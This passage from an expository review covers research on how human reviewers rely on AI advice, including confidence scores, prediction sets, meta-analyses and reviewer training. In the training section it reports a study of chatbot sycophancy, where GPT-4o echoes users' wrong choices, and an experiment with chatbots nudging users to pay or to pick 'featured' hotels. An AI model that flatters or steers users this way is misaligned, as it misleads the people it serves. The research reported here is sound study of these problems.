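Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, given these mistakes, a hospital should let either the AI or an unaided radiologist decide most cases, and should rarely show the AI's prediction to the radiologist. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the hospital should show them the prediction far more often. The conclusion may not apply to every hospital, because the study used an academic model from 2019 that gave only probabilities. The radiologists saw 50 examples of its output beforehand, and the researchers leave open whether more training or experience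 would correct the mistakes.

An AI's advice can also make reviewers contribute less of the independent evidence that makes them valuable. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and clinical histories. When they saw the AI's prediction, they engaged less with the history and kept their estimates closer to the prediction. Some reduction is reasonable, because a more precise reading of the image leaves less for the history to add. But the reduction was about 2.6 times as large as the paper's calculations justify, and it appeared in all but the most skilled groups. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant reduction on average, but the working paper found harm mainly in cases where the history should have helped most.

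### Judging one's own accuracy

Seeing an AI's output can also change a reviewer's confidence, which makes the two harder to compare. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents read 112 mammography examinations, which gave 2,230 readings of single breasts. Four weeks later, they saw the images again with their earlier answers and an AI's level of suspicion, and could revise both their BI-RADS category and their confidence.

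They changed the category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. In 325 readings, they changed their confidence but not the category. In 83% of cases, they said they made these changes because they trusted the AI over their first judgement. In about 6%, the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked.

The residents' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. Readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 70% to 81% of the total, while exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. This comparison slightly understates their improvement, because they got better at the important task of recognizing suspicious cases. Of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for BI-RADS category 4 or 5, the residents put 82% in those categories with the AI's help, up from 72%.

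No group looked at the images a second time without the AI, so part of the extra confidence may come from seeing a case again. The AI also gave a level of suspicion rather than a confidence score, so the experiment can't show whether residents copied its confidence. The chest X-ray experiment comes closer to measuring this, because the radiologists and the AI both gave probabilities. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%. But when radiologists reread the same X-ray at least two weeks later without the prediction, their estimates showed no sign of having moved towards it.

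A reviewer who asks "Am I surer than the AI?" after seeing its answer is therefore partly comparing the AI with itself. Recording a confidence level before seeing the answer avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee a better decision. Doctors in the heart-sound trial often gave up right answers they had already recorded.

People can also overestimate their own ability, which may be one reason participants in the lie-detection experiment replaced good verdicts from the AI with their own.

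Self-rated knowledge of AI can be misleading too. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested 410 human resources managers in Germany on a dashboard in which an AI ranked job applicants. The managers first rated their own AI literacy, including how well they could explain how AI applications make decisions. Each then saw a plain dashboard and one with an added explanation. The explanation was one of three types: a list of the features that had been important for the ranking, a description of what would have changed the result, or the AI's general criteria.

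All three types made managers rate the dashboard as more helpful and trustworthy on average. To test the managers' understanding, the researchers asked them whether five statements about each dashboard were true. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "you can't tell", so someone who guessed would get about 1.7 right on average.

| Average correct answers out of 5, without → with the explanation | Low self-rated AI literacy | Medium | High |
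|---|---|---|---|
| **Important features** | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
| **What would change the result** | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| **General criteria** | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

Only one explanation clearly helped, and only managers with high self-rated literacy benefited. This result is uncertain because these managers had done unusually badly on the plain dashboard, so part of their improvement may be a return to normal. The general criteria reduced understanding at every level of literacy, although managers liked the dashboard better when it included them.

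On the plain dashboard, the managers who rated their AI literacy highest scored lowest in all three groups. Kalff and Simbeck interpret this as a sign of overconfidence. Another possible reason, which they didn't test, is that people who feel knowledgeable are less willing to answer "you can't tell". Either way, a company that chose reviewers by asking how well they understand AI could end up with the people who misread this dashboard most.

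## How well people's trust follows a system's reliability

The human resources managers liked a dashboard better when it explained its general criteria, although they understood it less. Ratings like theirs are easy to collect but don't show whether people trust a system in the right cases. To measure that, researchers have to compare the answers people accept with the correct answers.

### What researchers measure

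The simplest measure of trust is the agreement rate, the share of all cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. It overstates trust, because a person and an AI often reach the same answer independently. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) therefore also reports the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the person gives up their own answer for the AI's. If a reviewer and an AI agree from the start in 70 of 100 cases, and the reviewer switches in 15 of the other 30, the agreement rate is 85% but the switch rate is 50%.

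*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) lists several further measures, including the weight of advice, which suits numerical answers. It is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure, divided by the gap between that figure and the person's first estimate. A doctor who estimates a risk of 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 30% has moved 10 points out of 40, which gives a weight of 0.25.

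All these measures can rise without any improvement in judgment. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, while a reviewer working alone would get 65 right. The table shows how the reviewer might do with three displays.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain display** | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80% | 68 |
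| **Display that raises trust** | 76 of 80 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 95% | 77 |
| **Display that exposes mistakes** | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 76% | 88 |

With the second display, the reviewer accepts more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, and still can't tell them apart. Accuracy goes up only because this AI is usually right. If it were right in only 40 cases, the same rise in acceptance would lower the number of correct decisions from 44 to 41. The third display has the lowest acceptance rate and the best results, and it is the only one with which the reviewer does better than the AI alone.

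Something like the second display appeared in an experiment by Lai and Tan, which Zhang and her coauthors discuss. People tried to spot deceptive text with an AI's help. The AI was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right 51% of the time. Every feature the researchers added made people more accurate, but also more willing to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong.

People's confidence can rise while accuracy falls. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) reports that people were more willing to use an algorithm, and more confident in their own predictions, when they could adjust its recommendations, but that allowing adjustments made the decisions less accurate.

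### Nine doctors and a coloured map

A medical study shows how hard it is to interpret a higher trust rating. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a program that outlines tuberculosis damage on MRI scans of the spine to help surgeons plan operations. The program analyses each scan many times with random parts of its network switched off, and colours the areas where its outline is uncertain.

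Nine doctors each judged 30 of these outlines, 15 with the coloured map and 15 without. With the map, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. They also rated the outlines' quality higher (3.7 versus 3.4), although the map doesn't change the outline.

The researchers had picked ten good outlines, ten middling ones and ten poor ones. Calibrated trust should go up for the good ones and down for the poor ones, but the paper reports only averages across all 30. An average of 3.8 could mean that the doctors gave 4.4 to the 20 better outlines and 2.6 to the ten poor ones. It could also mean that they gave 3.8 to every outline, in which case the map did not help them tell which ones to trust.

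The shorter review time is just as ambiguous. The doctors may have gone straight to the doubtful areas or looked less carefully at everything else. The study reports that the map marked the faulty area in four of five badly wrong outlines, but it didn't measure whether the doctors caught the program's mistakes.

The map does contain useful information. In the third of scans where the program was most uncertain, it misclassified 18.4% of pixels, compared with 2.1% in the third where it was least uncertain. Duan and colleagues suggest that scans below a certain level of uncertainty could go straight to automated measurement. But about one in ten outlines below that cut-off was unreliable, and a doctor who trusts the program more on every scan may be less likely to notice the unreliable ones.

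Trust rose by 0.9 points among the residents, the largest increase, and by 0.4 among the most senior doctors. The paper describes the residents' increase as the greatest benefit. But there were only three doctors at each level, and in the breast-imaging experiment misleading estimates swayed early-stage residents most. A better test would be to have doctors correct each outline and then compare their corrections with an expert's.

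### Showing a confidence score

Zhang and colleagues measured decisions by asking 72 people, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks, to predict whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and practised on 20 cases with the answers shown. In each of the next 40 cases, they made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. They earned five cents for a correct final answer and lost two cents for a wrong one.

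Some participants also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers checked that these figures were well calibrated and chose equal numbers of cases from each confidence band between 50% and 100%. People who saw the figures switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. People who didn't see them switched about equally often at every level of confidence. The figures helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability, but didn't measurably improve final accuracy.

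The researchers attribute this result to the same cases being hard for both the AI and people. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. People were right to doubt the AI when its score was low, but their own answers were no better. When the score was high, people usually agreed with the AI already, so there were few wrong answers that the score could help them correct.

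One version of the experiment tried to give people an advantage over the AI by hiding marital status, the most useful of the eight facts, from it. This made little difference, perhaps because the AI was almost as accurate without that fact. The experiment also had only 72 people across eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

A larger experiment did find one. In Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, 445 people predicted incomes, credit risks or whether students would pass a course. A third worked without AI, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Everyone learned the right answer after each case.

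People who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than those who saw the prediction alone, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The prediction had improved accuracy about four times as much as adding the uncertainty did. Seeing the uncertainty also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right, and they took no longer to decide.

In a second experiment, 600 people saw the AI's uncertainty as either a single value or a range, shown either on a dial or as a pattern of dots. The format made no significant difference to accuracy. Few people in either experiment did better than the AI advising them. In the first, 2 of the 150 people who saw only the AI's prediction did better, as did 7 of the 148 who also saw its uncertainty. The participants had no information that the AI lacked, so they had little basis for correcting it.

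To estimate uncertainty, Marusich and colleagues made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and measured how much the AI's predictions varied. They then used the known answers to check that the estimates were good before showing them to anyone. They describe the method as suitable for experiments but not for real use, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

The wording of a score may matter more than its graphic form. Cao and colleagues had members of the public judge 15 photographs of moles, three of them cancerous, with an AI that got 12 right. Calibrating the AI's percentages had no significant benefit on its own. Presenting the calibrated figures as frequencies, such as nine cases out of ten, helped people adjust their reliance and made them less likely to stick with their first answer. This fits the experiments in which doctors reasoned better with counts of people. Calibration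 may have had little effect partly because the original scores weren't bad. Their average error was 11 points before calibration and 6 points after.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the benefit of showing a confidence score depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Confidence scores improved people's judgements of Californians' incomes, and in the Irvine experiment with coloured dots, scores that separated right from wrong answers better helped more. But people in the fact-checking study also followed certainty scores that didn't indicate which verdicts were right. People seem to adjust their trust to the displayed number fairly readily, so their trust follows the system's reliability only if the number reflects that reliability.

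### Choosing from a set of answers

When a program gives a set such as "disease B or D", the reviewer still has to make the final choice, so researchers can't measure reliance just by counting how often people accept the set. Over-reliance here means choosing B or D because the program listed only those two, when the patient has A.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) calculates how often two imaginary people would choose the right answer from a program's set of possible answers. One is an expert who recognises the right answer whenever it is in the set, and the other picks at random. If each set contains two diseases and includes the right one 95% of the time, the expert will be right for 95% of patients and the guesser for 47.5%.

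Bellotti and Zhao explain that a higher confidence level requires larger sets, so the hospital could make the sets smaller by accepting a lower level. If sets with a single disease were right 80% of the time, both people would be right for 80% of patients, which is worse for the expert than using the larger sets but better for the guesser. The best confidence level therefore depends on how much the reviewers know, and most reviewers will know more than the guesser and less than the expert.

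*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) simulates more realistic behaviour, using the mistakes people made when labelling images to model how the same people would choose from a set. The simulation can't show whether a short list makes people look less carefully or stop considering other answers. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) covers what people should do rather than what they would do. It derives the best decision for someone who knows how often the sets contain the right answer and wants to limit the expected harm in the worst case.

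A trial of how real reviewers use prediction sets would need to record both their final accuracy and how often they look beyond the set when it doesn't contain the right answer. A set that improves accuracy on common diseases could still make doctors miss more rare ones.

### What the experiments show together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

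People with an AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64). If results follow a bell curve, the average person with an AI outperformed about 74% of people without one. But people with an AI did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. The combination beat both partners when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One research team's results show the contrast particularly well, because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both tasks:

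| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Identifying birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People who could hardly tell a fake review from a real one had little chance of recognising the AI's mistakes.

Whether an experiment displayed the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and neither did explanations or the type of participant. The researchers conclude that others in the field may wish to "de-emphasize this line of inquiry" and instead study how to divide the work between people and AI.

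This advice goes further than the evidence about confidence scores. The meta-analysis compares experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and these differences could hide a real effect. It also combines informative scores with uninformative ones. Experiments that randomly assign people to see a score or not are better evidence of its effect, and Marusich's study found a small benefit. The meta-analysis is still a good reason not to expect a large gain from showing people a percentage.

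The same three researchers published a successor in October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI. AI agents find the papers, extract the numbers and update the results as new studies appear. The first published version includes 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and its overall results are similar. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, so the second figure is based on much less evidence. It shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual results.

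Unlike the 2024 analysis, this one found that people gained more from an AI that explained its answers. They also gained more when they and the AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers treat both findings as exploratory because they made many comparisons. They don't report whether displaying confidence helped. They checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

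People may also trust the same advice more or less depending on where they think it came from. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had.

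The proposed mark was always wrong. Half of the teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh. The rest saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2, so the proposed mark was too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the estimated gap was 0.3 points, or 22% of the error with the colleague label. Teachers were thus more likely to let an unfairly low mark stand if they thought an AI had given it.

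For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference (1.9 points with a colleague and 1.8 with an AI). This estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be as large as the one for harsh marks. In an analysis of all the teachers together, however, the label's effect did depend on the direction of the error.

The teachers' opinions don't match their behaviour. On average, they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, yet they deferred to the AI more when it was harsh. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of this deference to a belief that the harsh AI was competent, which is hard to reconcile with those ratings. The teachers also gave the ratings after their marks, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

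The effect seemed strongest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although these group differences are uncertain. A school that chose the teachers most confident with technology to check an AI's marking might not get the most careful checkers.

### Could participants have known the right answer?

Many experiments conclude that people rely on AI too much or too little. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that most of these experiments can't support this conclusion, because participants didn't have enough information to work out the best decision. Someone who leaves their umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 5% hasn't made a mistake just because it rains. Researchers should judge the decision by what the person could have known when they made it.

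One paper describes an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book a flight. An AI predicts whether it will be delayed and gives its confidence, but participants don't learn how often flights are delayed or exactly what the confidence refers to. If the AI predicts a delay with 70% confidence, this could mean that 70% of such predictions are right, so the chance of a delay is 70%. It could also mean that the AI recognises 70% of delayed flights and 70% of punctual ones. If one flight in ten is delayed, the chance is then only 21%. Two sensible people could therefore make opposite decisions, and the researcher would count one of them as biased.

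The three researchers examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the authors drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and 7 did so in every condition. Four papers didn't contain enough detail to tell.

Hullman and colleagues recommend that researchers tell participants which outcomes are possible, how they will score each decision, and enough about the probabilities to work out the best choice. They also recommend paying participants by the same rule researchers later use to judge them, which only 7 of the 39 studies did. In 14 studies, everyone received the same payment.

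They also recommend comparing people with the best result anyone could have achieved, which is often far below 100%. Suppose an AI's calibrated scores average 70% on yes-or-no questions, and participants have no other information. Their best strategy is to accept every answer, which makes them right 70% of the time. By the usual count, these participants over-rely on the AI in 30% of cases, but they couldn't have done better.

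The criticism doesn't apply to comparisons between randomly assigned groups. If people who see an AI's uncertainty make more accurate decisions than people who don't, the display caused the improvement, whatever the participants knew. The same goes for the effects of confidence scores on switching and of the AI label on teachers' marks. But such differences don't show that people in either group were irrational. In the lie-detection experiment, for example, the instructions didn't mention that half of the statements contained lies.

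Neither the census experiment nor Marusich's was among the 46 studies. The census experiment comes fairly close to the recommended standard, because participants knew the payment for each outcome, practised with the answers shown and saw calibrated scores. Teachers in the Greek experiment could work out the fair mark from the list of correct answers, but the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, so teachers had no financial reason to take care.

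### Online participants and working reviewers

Most of the evidence about displayed confidence comes from people doing short online tasks for a few dollars. They differ from working reviewers in ways that could make the results overstate or understate how well reviewers' trust follows a system's reliability.

Participants in online studies often get immediate feedback, which reviewers rarely get, and they see many mistakes in a short time. An AI that is wrong in one case in five will make about eight mistakes in a session of 40 cases, so participants have good reason to stay alert. If a hospital's program is wrong in one case in 200, a doctor who reads 40 scans a day will see one mistake a week on average.

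But a reviewer may know things that the AI doesn't, such as the patient's history. A low score is then more useful than it was in the census experiment, because the reviewer has better information to rely on. The bird experiment suggests how much people can gain from an AI when they are good at the task.

The two meta-analyses differ on whether the type of participant matters. In the 2024 analysis it made no significant difference, but in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, people from online task marketplaces gained less from AI than others. This could be because they have less expertise or motivation, or because researchers give them different tasks.

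Recruiting professionals doesn't solve the problem if the task is unlike their work. The Greek teachers marked one exercise with the correct answers already pointed out, whereas a teacher with 30 essays has to find the mistakes first. The nine doctors looked at real scans, but they rated the outlines instead of correcting them, and no patient's operation depended on what they missed.

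## Whether these competences can be taught and tested

An organisation can try to improve its reviewers by teaching them how AI works, teaching them statistics, letting them practise on cases where the system fails, or giving them a working rule, such as writing down their own view before they see the AI's. Almost any course can make people feel more competent, so the most useful studies also measured their decisions.

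### Learning how AI works

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a game in which people play a language model in training. Players predict the next word of a text, imitate sample answers and choose the better of two replies, and their score changes after each choice. The 274 participants either played the game or watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each then used a chatbot that asked for a donation to a children's charity, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels, favouring certain "featured" ones.

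Players rated their own AI literacy at 55 out of 70 on average, compared with 51 in the video group. Their odds of paying or choosing the featured hotel were also 42% lower, although this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). If half of the video group had done either, about 37% of the players would have.

But players were also less often persuaded in the charity scenario, where giving isn't a mistake. The game may therefore have made people resist both good and bad advice, as the warnings in Singapore did.

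*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) describes an experiment in teaching people about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots did four survival exercises, ranking the options alone and then again after a conversation with GPT-4o. Halfway through, everyone watched a short video about AI literacy and sycophancy. A second video gave 32 of them five ways to counter sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a question. The other 28 got general advice on writing clear prompts.

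After the specific advice, the chatbot was much less likely to put a user's wrong choice at the same rank the user had given it (odds ratio 0.26). It was just as likely to repeat the wrong choice somewhere in its list, and people's final rankings became no more accurate. Because both groups had learned about sycophancy from the first video, the comparison can't measure the effect of that general lesson.

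Doctors who had taken a much longer course still followed bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six suggestions. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

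Doctors who saw the flawed suggestions scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, the loss there was about twice as large. The course may have prevented an even bigger loss, but the trial had no group of untrained doctors for comparison.

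### Training in probability

Practice with feedback can improve people's calibration, at least on the kind of question they practise. For *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each. Participants became much better calibrated, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. They did somewhat better on several related tasks after the training, but no better on two others.

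A short lesson can also have a lasting effect. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), by Welton Chang and colleagues, describes a training module for volunteers in a four-year forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence community. The module took less than an hour and taught habits such as starting from a base rate. Trained forecasters' probabilities were 6% to 11% more accurate than those of an untrained group, on a standard score based on the gap between forecast and outcome.

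Weather forecasters are the usual example of well-calibrated professionals. When Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined American rain forecasts in the 1970s, the stated probabilities closely matched how often it rained. Feedback partly explains this, since forecasters predict the same kind of event hundreds of times a year and learn the outcome within a day or so, whatever they predicted. They also have weather models and good records of how often it rains locally.

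Few reviewers get such feedback at work, but a hospital could provide practice like that in the coloured-dot experiment by using old cases with known outcomes. For base rates, teaching reviewers to turn percentages into counts of people seems more useful than teaching them Bayes' formula. *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, 2001) compared the two methods and found that the benefits of learning to use counts lasted longer.

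All these studies trained people to state or calculate probabilities. Few studies have tested whether such training makes professionals better at deciding when to accept or reject an AI's output.

### Practice on cases where the system fails

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) tested onboarding, which is training on a particular system before someone starts to use it. People practised on selected examples meant to show where an AI went wrong. About half worked out where its errors lay, and those people performed better afterwards.

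In a follow-up study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people the pattern instead of leaving them to guess it. They first recorded how 25 people judged whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light, with and without an AI's help. A program then looked for groups of similar photographs in which people tended to trust the AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should have used it. A language model described each group in words, and the program refined the description by comparing it with similar photographs outside the group. New participants then learned the resulting rules, each of which was to use or ignore the AI in a certain kind of case.

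The researchers tested the method on traffic lights and on multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5. They also tried showing on screen, during the task, the recommendation to use or ignore the AI. Each traffic-light group had about 50 participants.

| Share of correct answers | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| **AI alone** | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| **Person alone** | 78.5% | 52.8% |
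| **Person with AI** | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| **Person with AI, after onboarding** | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| **Person with AI and on-screen recommendations** | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| **Person with AI, onboarding and recommendations** | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Onboarding improved people's accuracy at spotting traffic lights in photographs by about 5 percentage points (p = 0.042), and they decided faster. It had no effect on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI was so much better than people at these questions that people had little to learn about when to overrule it. GPT-3.5's explanations also sometimes revealed that it was unsure.

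It's less clear that the choice of practice cases made the difference. Another group practised on traffic-light cases chosen by an older method and got 80.4% right. That wasn't significantly better than no onboarding, but it wasn't clearly worse than 82.6%, so some of the benefit may have come from practice in general. Participants also took the test immediately, and nobody knows whether they would have remembered the rules a month later.

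Rules also go out of date when a developer updates the system, and someone then has to collect new cases with known answers. The exercise in *To Err Is AI!* avoids some of this work by having people look for an AI's weaknesses themselves, but it left them too distrustful.

Teaching people about their own accuracy can have the same side effect. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial with 87 people who had misjudged how well they did on a task. Overall, the tutorial did not significantly change how they relied on an AI. It helped those who had overestimated themselves but made reliance worse among those who had underestimated themselves. A trainer would therefore need to test people first and give the tutorial only to the overconfident ones.

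### Writing down one's own view first

A working rule appeals to a busy organisation because people can follow it without having to understand anything new. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people chose which ingredient of a meal to replace to cut carbohydrates, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice before seeing it, wait for it or ask for it.

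When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, the share of people who followed it fell from 64% to 48% under these rules. Overall performance didn't improve (33% of choices were the best possible, compared with 35% without the rules), so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. People who had no AI did best on the cases the AI got wrong, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% under the rules.

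*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compares people who judged a case before seeing an AI's assessment with people who judged it afterwards. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read testimony about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the testimony, and 66% of those who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards.

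This support for the rule weakened once the first group saw the AI's assessment and could revise their answers. Only 43% were then right, not significantly more than the 34% among people who had seen the AI's assessment first. Few adopted the AI's wrong verdict outright, but many changed their answer to "medium". The doctors in the heart-sound trial also gave up right answers they had already entered. When the AI was right, people who saw its assessment first made better judgements (63% were right in both of these cases, compared with 35%).

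In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with and without a language model. The doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference materials, 82% when they gave their own view before consulting the AI and 85% when the AI went first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The AI alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, and the researchers hadn't planted any errors in its advice, so the trial provides little evidence about whether doctors can catch bad advice.

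It did reveal a different problem with doctors going first, because they pasted their answers into the chat where the AI was supposed to assess the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should write down a diagnosis and keep it out of the prompt.

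Recording a first view is still useful for measuring reliance, because it shows when the AI changed the reviewer's mind.

### How to test a reviewer

A useful test uses cases with known right answers and shows the reviewer the AI's output and score as they would appear at work. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) scores four behaviours separately: following right advice, following wrong advice, overriding right advice and overriding wrong advice. A tester can use these to calculate the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts (over-reliance) and the share of its right outputs that the reviewer rejects (under-reliance).

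Scoring reviewers on accuracy alone can favour one who never checks. If the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, a reviewer who accepts everything scores 95%, while one who catches all five errors but also rejects ten correct outputs scores 90%.

The test should include confident errors and right answers with low scores, because a reviewer who only follows the score will get both wrong. Suppose a test has 80 cases, with 20 right and 20 wrong outputs at high confidence and the same at low confidence. A reviewer who accepts every high-confidence output and rejects every low-confidence one will accept half of the wrong outputs (over-reliance) and reject half of the right ones (under-reliance), which is what tossing a coin would achieve on average. But if the scores are informative in real work, penalising the reviewer for using them would be unfair. A second set of cases, with the usual relation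 between scores and accuracy, can show whether the reviewer uses good scores well.

An ordinary sample of work contains too few errors for such a test. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, 100 cases contain about five errors. If a reviewer catches four of them, the reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. Even a reviewer who catches only half of all errors in the long run would catch at least four of the five about 20% of the time. To measure a catch rate of around 80% to within 10 percentage points, a tester needs about 60 errors, or about 1,200 ordinary cases.

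Testers therefore add errors to the test cases. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) used 50 knee X-rays on which an AI made 15 mistakes, eight missed cases of arthritis and seven false alarms. The researchers chose the images to produce these numbers, so they don't reflect the AI's usual error rate. Even 15 errors are too few to grade one person reliably. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which had 12 wrong suggestions, a radiologist who caught six could have a true catch rate anywhere from 21% to 79%. Experiments of this size can compare groups but can't reliably distinguish one radiologist from another.

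A test full of errors may also make people unusually alert. An employer could instead slip a few known errors into everyday work and add up the results over a year, provided someone removes each planted error before it can affect a patient or customer. The answer key must also be right. If experts disagree about an X-ray, a reviewer who departs from the official answer may have seen something that the people who set it missed.

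Researchers have proposed tests of AI knowledge built around a particular occupation. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, developed one for a US Navy course on operating robots. Two groups of thirteen trainees took six short units on using AI. They improved significantly on quizzes about the units, but not on a standard AI-literacy test or a revised version of it. Some standard questions, such as which fields count as part of AI, had little to do with the job. Others were out of date, including one based on the assumption that people were better than AI at proving mathematical theorems.

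The new test uses workplace scenarios. In one question, an AI predicts failures in aircraft landing gear, but the engineers' reports used to check it contain vague entries such as "mechanical issue". The trainee has to recognise that inconsistent labels may stop the AI from learning useful patterns. Scores on the new test correlated more strongly with how well people trained an image-recognition model than scores on the revised standard test did (0.61 compared with 0.43), but less strongly with how well they collected and organised photographs (0.39 compared with 0.51). These figures come from only ten people, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Trainees took the new test only after the course, so it is unclear whether it can measure what they learned.

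To test a reviewer this way, an examiner might show a mammography score of 80 and ask how many of 100 women with that score have cancer. The question would directly test knowledge of the system, but a reviewer could answer correctly and still accept a bad output under time pressure.

### Losing skill through long use

Training might also have to make up for what reviewers forget. *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the decay of a person's skill because an AI now does the work. Beginners instead risk never acquiring the skill.

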